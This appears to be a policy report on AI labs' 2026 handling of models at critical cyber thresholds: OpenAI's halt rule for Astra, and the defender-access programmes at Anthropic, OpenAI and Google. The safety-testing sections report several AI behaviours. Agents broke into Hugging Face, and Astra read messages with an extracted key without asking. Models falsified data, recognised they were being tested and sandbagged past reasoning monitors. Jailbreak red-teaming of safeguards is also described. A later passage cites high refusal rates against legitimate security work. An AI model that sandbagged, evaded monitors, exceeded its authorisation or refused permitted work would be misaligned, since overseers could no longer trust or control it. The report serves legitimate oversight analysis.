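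OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described a reversal of roles. Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious company in public, had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

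OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The general release followed two days later, with advanced cyber work still limited to a few testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

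### Two causes for the pauses

OpenAI slowed down both because of the threshold finding and because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

| What OpenAI stopped | Cause | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
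| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the stricter security requirements | The threshold finding | Case by case; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned training run | Both | 28 August |

On 1 September, OpenAI explained that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. The pause could easily be mistaken for compliance with the Critical rule, because *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported it alongside the framework's commitment to stop development, and OpenAI's own post of 18 August gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop training after an accident,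 but weak evidence that it will stop because a model has crossed a threshold.

The finding itself led to narrower limits. OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that was not secure enough and applied its strictest security to the rest. It had already required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in training or testing. After the finding, it extended that monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

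The causes overlap. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company wanted more evidence of Astra's alignment and better containment before restarting the largest run.

### The evidence for Critical

Astra's perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench counted for little by itself, because of the risk that the model had seen the flaws before. OpenAI's newer version, with 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, was more informative. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on it while generating far less text. OpenAI also reported large gains on tests of other skills:

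| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to OpenAI's own containment systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete a long attack made up of many steps | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The programs in SRE-Bench were privately written, and all but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were previously unknown, so memorization cannot easily explain those results.

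The evidence that Astra is highly skilled is stronger than the evidence that it meets every part of the definition of Critical. One route to Critical requires working attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems, and OpenAI's account of its expert assessments describes two, on a browser and an operating system. Irregular's tests also turned up previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue that Astra was still at High, which would have avoided the halt rule, but it chose the more cautious classification.

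### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack, or it could attack without authorisation. OpenAI built separate protections against each.

The main published result on misuse comes from a set of cyber requests written to trick models into helping. Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI had designed the requests to defeat its earlier models.

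Astra's own score is more informative. The model failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Half of the requests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had probably learned more than how to recognise familiar tricks. However, the test measured the model alone. In public use, other programs screen conversations and can block answers, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

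OpenAI also tested the model and those programs together. Its automated searches found new ways to get help developing attacks, and the company added protections against them. Four private organisations then looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This result is more reassuring because they could see more of how the safeguards responded than an ordinary user can. But they did their testing before release, and attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

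To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an opportunity to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, cheated this way in about 55% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a secret access key and used it to read messages without asking.

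#### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results from a similar experiment. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tests in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much that affected its behaviour. Still, the results suggest that Astra's restraint depends partly on how clearly its instructions set limits.

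Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and about 51% at the maximum, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Given this awareness and the three days Apollo had for its work, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

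On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits. It added that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI relies on monitoring in case a model's alignment fails. Other AI systems examine Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI acknowledged at release that misbehaviour was harder for such systems to detect in Astra than in its predecessor.

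One reason is that Astra writes down less of its reasoning and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. It can also control what it writes. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time at one comparable length, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could also do much more without writing any reasoning. Under that condition, it estimated the model's time horizon on mathematics problems (the length of task it can complete half the time) at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

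A model could deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A model that sandbagged on its own initiative could score below a capability threshold it had actually reached, and so never trigger a response.

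Most of the failures occurred when OpenAI had told Astra to evade its monitors, which limits what they show. The company also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In a sabotage test, a specialised monitor with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught almost every attempt, although the system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alarm.

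OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better aligned than its predecessor. Accepting less monitoring in exchange for better alignment is reasonable only if the evidence of better alignment is sound, and much of that evidence comes from tests that Astra may have recognised as tests. Monitoring is supposed to catch cases where such evidence is misleading, so losing some monitoring weakens OpenAI's argument for accepting the loss. The company has promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card does not specify the limit.

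### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The halt rule in OpenAI's framework applies until the company specifies a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but did not do so in time.

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the original, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that could hack autonomously. But when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement linked to the version from April 2025. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November cover a tool for stopping AI workloads and new guidelines for model behaviour, but no new framework.

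On 18 November, eleven weeks after the release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the closest thing to a published standard. It describes OpenAI's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. These measures are concrete, but they cover OpenAI's most advanced models in general. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework or a separate standard for Critical.

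#### The case that OpenAI complied

The rule requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it. On 7 August the company set stricter security requirements and stopped the work on Astra that failed to meet them. If a halt is meant to prevent dangerous development under weak safeguards, work that already met the new requirements could safely continue. Some of that work had to continue, because OpenAI needed to run the model to find out whether it was Critical and whether the safeguards worked.

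OpenAI also acted before it was certain that the Critical threshold had been reached. From 7 August until 1 September, its position was that it could not rule this out, and it could have used that uncertainty as a loophole to argue that the rule did not yet apply. It restarted the large training run only after the new requirements were in place. Before the release, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards, and its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model on those terms.

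#### The case that OpenAI wrote the standard as it went

The instruction to halt development makes no exception for work that meets interim requirements. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz had summarised the Critical level as "do not train further", and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did not do either of these things. On 18 August, some training of Astra already met the stricter requirements and did not have to stop, while the company was still putting its stronger security controls in place.

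On 1 September, OpenAI gave its clearest public account of what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, in the same announcement in which it judged Astra's safeguards good enough. Such safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious use and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful action by the model. OpenAI gave no figure for either requirement, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 80%, or a further fall in monitorability, would have stopped the release. Because of this vagueness, the blog ailabwatch had concluded when the framework came out that the framework was not much of a commitment.

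The finding's initial uncertainty also helps OpenAI less than it seems to. Even if the rule applied only from 1 September, OpenAI needed a complete Critical standard by that day, because it had already restarted large-scale training for future versions of Astra. Some press coverage was openly sceptical of how quickly the company went from warning to release. The headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also included the words "releases it anyway".

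#### Which reading is stronger

The partial pause is easier to defend than the missing standard. Exempting well-protected work from the pause departs from the rule's wording but can still serve its purpose, and a complete stop would also have delayed the safety tests. The value of a standard, however, depends on writing it before the company has a finished model it wants to sell. OpenAI published the framework sixteen months before the first warning about Astra, and it appears to have done much of the work on the standard in the four weeks after that warning. The resulting safeguards may be good, but the company was setting the requirements while preparing to release the model that had to meet them.

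A dated copy of the internal standard and a list of the training OpenAI did on Astra before that date would do much to settle the dispute. OpenAI has described its controls in some detail but does not appear to have published either record.

OpenAI may drop the halt rule when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal obligations, already defines its highest tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as Critical. At that tier, it bars deployment if the remaining risk is too high and lets development continue if the risk is acceptable, rather than ordering a halt. OpenAI's conduct in August fits that approach better than it fits the Preparedness Framework. A new version could turn the emergency controls into a proper Critical standard, or it could remove the halt and let the company judge each case.

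## How do programmes that give defenders access first work?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran a programme that gave vetted defenders earlier or fuller access to its most capable models than the public had. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and let a few dozen organisations use it. OpenAI released its general models with their advanced cyber abilities blocked, and unblocked some of those abilities for users it had verified. Google held back Gemini 4 Argon for thirteen days and then released it with safeguards. Anthropic has since moved to much the same arrangement as OpenAI.

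### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its staff had spent a few weeks using Mythos Preview to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, and the model had found some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without human steering. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety. The company wanted to give defenders time to use the ability before attackers had an equivalent.

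Anthropic chose the first participants. The eleven outside launch partners were seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. Partners used the model directly on their own code and on open-source code. They could have it search for flaws, examine programs without their source code, or simulate attacks on the partners' own systems.

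On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the test for choosing them was whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

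#### Whether the scaling policy required the limit

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because it still had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Its announcement does not cite the Responsible Scaling Policy. The July 2026 version of that policy has no threshold for hacking skill. If the version in force in April had none either, the policy could not have required Anthropic to limit the release because of a cyber finding alone.

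The evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that management decided to restrict the model. Mythos Preview might also have been close to one of the policy's other thresholds, such as the one for automated research. But Anthropic presented the model's cyber abilities as the reason for the whole programme. It set no date for ending the restriction and tied wider access to progress on safeguards, which it would judge for itself.

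#### From Mythos Preview to the models now on sale

Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It intended to refine its safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing later models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. On 2 June it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Only a week later, it announced Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class of models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

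The design of Fable 5 may explain the quick change. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Fable 5 made the model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work. Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. A block on everything an attacker might want can be strong, but it is imprecise because it also stops legitimate security work. Anthropic could release the model once it accepted that drawback, but it then needed a way to lift the block for defenders.

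Glasswing members thus had the model for about nine weeks before Anthropic announced a public version, and many partners had started several weeks before the programme's launch. Members kept their advantage after that because the public version, Fable 5, lacked the abilities that mattered most for finding and testing flaws. They moved on to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has continued to offer a public model with those abilities blocked alongside a less restricted one, except during a brief suspension in June ordered by the US government. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes the two 5.1 models as identical except that vetted users get looser safeguards with Mythos.

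In August Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Through a product called Claude Security, the model scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Security companies are building Mythos 5 into their own products in a similar way. Customers receive patches or alerts but cannot prompt the model to produce an attack. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, since a malicious user has little opportunity to steer the model. The arrangement suits organisations that need to fix their code but have no security researchers of their own, although an attacker who stole a list of unpatched flaws could still use it.

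#### Anthropic's current admission rules

Since 6 October Anthropic has admitted defenders to its least restricted models through three tiers. Existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest, Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, gives these terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work that Anthropic unblocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
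|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers specialise in attack | Authorised simulated attacks, building exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids or flight software | Authorised attacks on those systems, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

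The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe the intended work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and attests that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also attest to background checks and control of its staff's devices, and provide evidence of real testing work, such as professional certifications or a redacted report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

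Members may normally work only on their own organisation's systems, but they can also look for flaws independently and report them to the owners. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

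Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. However, organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. They may have good reasons for secrecy, but the exemption weakens the monitoring meant to catch dishonest approved users and people using stolen accounts.

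### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer obstacles in security work, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, explains why the company preferred open applications to a chosen list. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed to rely on objective criteria, identity checks and evidence about how people use the models, and to automate more of the process over time. The practical objection is strong, because Anthropic estimated in June that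 hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and no company could select so many by hand. But identity checks are much better at establishing who applicants are than at predicting what they will do.

#### What verification unlocks

By May OpenAI had three levels of access to its GPT-5.5 models. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates them on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a server to test it on, but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, ran the attack and broke into a test system.

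OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview. The company had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many security teams were still facing high refusal rates across the leading models. By then, OpenAI was expanding the programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red.

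Daybreak Blue removes the automatic screening of cyber requests for approved defenders, which helps with everyday tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. The model may still refuse, so Daybreak Red offers specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares results by level of access on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. For this kind of work, the important decision was therefore whom to admit to Red.

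OpenAI controls access through identity checks, legal attestations, limits on approved uses, and monitoring. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account much harder to steal. OpenAI strongly encourages members who use its coding tool, Codex, to switch on an automatic review of risky actions before they run, though the review was optional when OpenAI announced it.

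#### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI also used Daybreak to stagger the release of Astra. The model went to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Defenders gained a more lasting advantage from the abilities that OpenAI withheld from the general release.

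On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work, which it also rates Critical. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), a select group of Daybreak Red customers got the model first, and OpenAI said it would extend access to all Red customers later. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the narrow start to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. All Red customers are eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they must meet a further requirement for GPT-6 Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

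These specialised models increasingly differ from the public ones in skill as well as in which requests they accept. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks, but the results were mixed, and it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Some of that gain presumably comes from Astra. But if specialised training adds skill, an attacker who gets past the public model's safeguards will still have a weaker tool than approved defenders.

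OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set. Vetting users cannot ensure this, because an honest defender's agent may still attack systems without authorisation, as OpenAI's own agents did at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally is hard to reconcile with how it runs the programme's upper tier, though it fits the lower tier better. OpenAI chose the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber. Even when individuals apply to Daybreak, approval is not automatic, and OpenAI considers their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" as well as their identity and intended use. Considering that ability may direct scarce access to the people who can do the most good with it, but it requires somebody at OpenAI to judge whose defensive work matters most. Axios had observed in June that selective access was giving AI companies a say in which defenders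 could use the best tools.

### Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced Fairwind, Google's programme for defenders, on 2 September as limited access to Google's cyberdefence tools for governments and trusted partners. On 30 September, Google first released Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, through Fairwind.

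*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Fairwind members and Google's internal teams received a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. Google said Argon could find, confirm and patch critical flaws without human help. The cloud security company Wiz, an early user, applied it in a free programme that scans critical public infrastructure for serious weaknesses.

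Google said it restricted access because releasing abilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach". It wanted feedback from the early testers while it adjusted the guardrails and strengthened its protections against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also had monitors watch the model's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google also wanted to avoid misuse by hackers and was voluntarily giving the US government early access.

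Neither Zorz nor eNCA mentions a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, so their reports do not establish that Argon had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. The framework allows trusted access both before and after a finding, so Google could have limited access to Argon in either case, or simply as a precaution. OpenAI, by contrast, publicly tied its restrictions on Astra to a particular threshold.

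The restricted period ended on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that the model was available to everyone, including developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Some of that access required payment. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that Google was bringing the model to the Gemini app for Pro and Ultra subscribers. Google had designed the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, so the public did not get what the Fairwind members had received.

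About two weeks later, Google did the same with a stronger model. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reported that Gemini 4 Carbon was going first to vetted defenders through Fairwind. By then, Google routinely gave defenders early access to new models.

### Withholding a model or blocking some of its abilities

The main advantage of withholding a whole model is that it works before anyone has built good safeguards. Attackers without access cannot trick the model into helping them, so the developer has to worry mainly about theft, dishonest partners and the model's own behaviour. It can also know its users well when it has only about 50 organisations to supervise, as in Glasswing's first two months. The disadvantage is that everyone else has to wait, even for harmless uses. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with the highest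 coding scores then recorded, but its cybersecurity capabilities delayed access for people who wanted it for ordinary programming.

Blocking particular abilities avoids most of that drawback and lets the developer admit far more defenders. It also exposes the model to attack from the first day, because anyone with an account can try to get around the safeguards. Astra, for example, sometimes failed to refuse requests designed to trick it, so OpenAI depended on its other layers of protection. A developer without reliable safeguards cannot responsibly use this design, even if it vets users well.

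The two designs also differ in how long they can last. A company that withholds a popular model will face pressure to release it, and both Anthropic and Google moved on to public versions within ten weeks. Blocking one set of abilities inconveniences fewer people and can continue indefinitely. In May OpenAI expected to broaden access as its methods for verifying users and detecting misuse improved, which suggests that its programme will keep growing without ever admitting everyone. Defenders would then keep their advantage until attackers got an equally capable model elsewhere or bypassed the safeguards.

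Google's version combines the designs. The company held Argon back while it tested its guardrails with a small group, then relied on them as the main protection. The weakness is that a company can shorten the restricted stage whenever it judges the guardrails ready, and outsiders have little evidence to check that judgement.

### Who is left out

#### Small software maintainers

Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects run by a few volunteers. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access favours companies that can afford expensive contracts, while independent maintainers have to deal with the flaws the new tools find in their code. These maintainers may get many more reports without more help fixing the flaws.

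All three companies' early releases went largely to established organisations, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since opened access to smaller ones. Anthropic's Defense Access lets individual maintainers confirm reported flaws. Building exploits requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. The identity check would also exclude pseudonymous maintainers who do not want to give a company their real name.

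OpenAI offers maintainers subsidised access to Daybreak, though its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor use of a model. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes another approach, in which the security firm Trail of Bits checks the models' findings and helps develop patches before maintainers decide what to accept. Under this approach, volunteer maintainers don't have to sort good reports from bad ones or pass any vetting. It covers 65 projects so far, a tiny share of those in use.

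#### Hospitals and other local services

Anthropic estimates that an attack on a typical Glasswing partner could affect more than 100 million people, so a single hospital would rarely qualify. A company that supplies software to thousands of hospitals is a better candidate, because fixing its product protects every hospital that installs the update. Giving the limited places to such suppliers is sensible, but it doesn't protect a hospital's own network, where old equipment or a badly configured server may be the weak point.

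A hospital can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access if it has the required login protections and someone to do the work. If it relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply instead and get separate approval to serve clients. Hospitals without security staff will probably depend on free help or on products that run these models in the background. Google says Wiz's scans with Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Zorz notes that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it.

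#### Foreign governments

Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners are all based in the United States, and Anthropic presented the programme partly as a way to keep the US and its allies ahead. The June expansion added organisations from outside the US, apparently including NATO and ENISA. Anthropic's current rules let government testing teams apply for Red Team Access. For the highest tier, however, a foreign electricity company would have to pass a review involving the US government, so a state on poor terms with the US has little reason to expect that its infrastructure operators would get access.

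OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart so that they could evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards. Google's Fairwind is open to governments in principle, but Google decides which of them count as trusted.

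## Is giving defenders access first consistent with the frameworks?

Giving defenders a dangerous model first is consistent with a framework that makes release depend on safeguards, as long as the developer separately protects against the harms that user vetting cannot prevent. If a framework requires a halt to development, giving defenders access is inconsistent with it until the halt ends. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind permit giving defenders access first but do not require it, and none specifies when that access should begin or end.

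### The argument for consistency

A company that calls a model dangerous and then hands it to outside organisations seems to contradict itself. The argument that it does not runs as follows:

1. A capability threshold describes what a model can do.
2. The safeguards that a framework requires depend on the particular deployment, including who will use the model and how.
3. Choosing the users carefully can lower the risk of a deployment.
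4. Therefore, a model over a threshold may go to vetted users even if it is too dangerous for the public.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that choosing who gets access lowers the risk enough and that the framework allows such a model to be deployed at all.

#### Do thresholds describe only the model?

The first premise fits OpenAI's framework best. OpenAI separates capability from risk and notes that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. Anthropic uses the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and its sabotage threshold depends partly on how much access a system has, so a company could stay below that threshold by limiting where it uses a model.

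Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks depends partly on who will use the model. If assessors assume that only vetted people will use it, the company could count the same vetting twice, first to conclude that the model is below the level and then to show that its safeguards are adequate. It can avoid this by assessing the model as though anyone could use it and counting the vetting only as a safeguard.

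#### Do safeguards depend on the deployment?

The second premise is true of safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses them for each proposed deployment and can recommend different release conditions if the safeguards are inadequate. A significant change in those conditions, such as publishing the weights, can require a new assessment, so permission to give defenders a model does not automatically extend to the public.

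Other requirements apply whoever the users are, such as OpenAI's security controls at High and its safeguards during development at Critical.

#### Does choosing the users lower the risk?

Vetting works against only some of the ways a model can cause harm.

| Route to harm | Effect of admitting only vetted defenders | Protection still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses the model | Large, because the developer can turn away people it distrusts | Monitoring, in case an applicant deceives the developer |
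| Someone steals a defender's account or recruits one of its staff | Mixed, because there are fewer accounts but each one unlocks more | Stronger logins, staff checks, limits on use |
| An attacker steals the weights | Little, because the developer stores the weights however few customers it has | Security for the weights |
| One of the developer's own employees misuses the model | None | Internal access limits and monitoring |
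| The model acts without authorisation | Little, because an honest user's task can go wrong | Alignment, containment and monitoring |

Even against misuse, vetting becomes less reliable as a programme grows. Suppose each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the model or losing control of an account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure is about 5% with 50 users and about 95% with 3,000. These figures are only illustrative, and monitoring may catch a failure before it does serious damage. But the number of users matters at the Critical level, where OpenAI's framework warns that a single actor could cause a catastrophe.

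Trust is also hard to test. OpenAI's framework suggests only one test of trust-based access, which is to admit wider groups gradually and watch for abuse. This reveals a dishonest user only after the abuse has begun. ailabwatch similarly objects to treating records of past jailbreaks as evidence of safety, since they reveal little about what a sophisticated team could do with a new model. But it also predicts that small-scale misuse will come to light before large-scale misuse, and a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts. Gradual admission is therefore reasonable where early abuse would do limited damage, but it is a poor safeguard where the first abuse could be catastrophic.

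Trusted access can also increase the danger from the model itself. OpenAI's framework notes that refusals and monitoring meant to stop malicious users also limit what a misaligned model can do, and developers relax some of these protections for defenders. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full cyber abilities. In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the break-in. A version for defenders may therefore need tighter containment than the public version to make up for the protections it lacks.

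### What a halt leaves for defenders

OpenAI's rule for High allows a release once the safeguards are good enough, so vetting defenders can help satisfy it. The Critical rule applies earlier, and if a model is still in training when a halt begins, the company has no finished model to give to anyone.

Defenders should get access to a finished model only after the company has written a Critical standard and met it. This case is harder because an order to halt "further development", read literally, would let a company stop training and lend the existing version to a few browser maintainers. That reading defeats the rule's purpose, since a model too dangerous to develop without the standard is also too dangerous to send outside the company without it. Preparing a model for outside use also often takes more training, for instance to keep it within the limits its users set, and the order halts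 that training even when read literally.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) supports the same order. It models a release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, and recommends giving defenders early access to dual-use models that have already cleared the threshold for deployment. It does not treat early access as a way around that threshold.

If attackers already have a similar model, a halt deprives defenders of a tool they urgently need. The developer can reduce that harm by using the existing version itself, under its strictest security, to find flaws in critical software and report them to maintainers. Defenders would get the findings but not the model, and the developer would not have to train it further.

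### Risk without benefits

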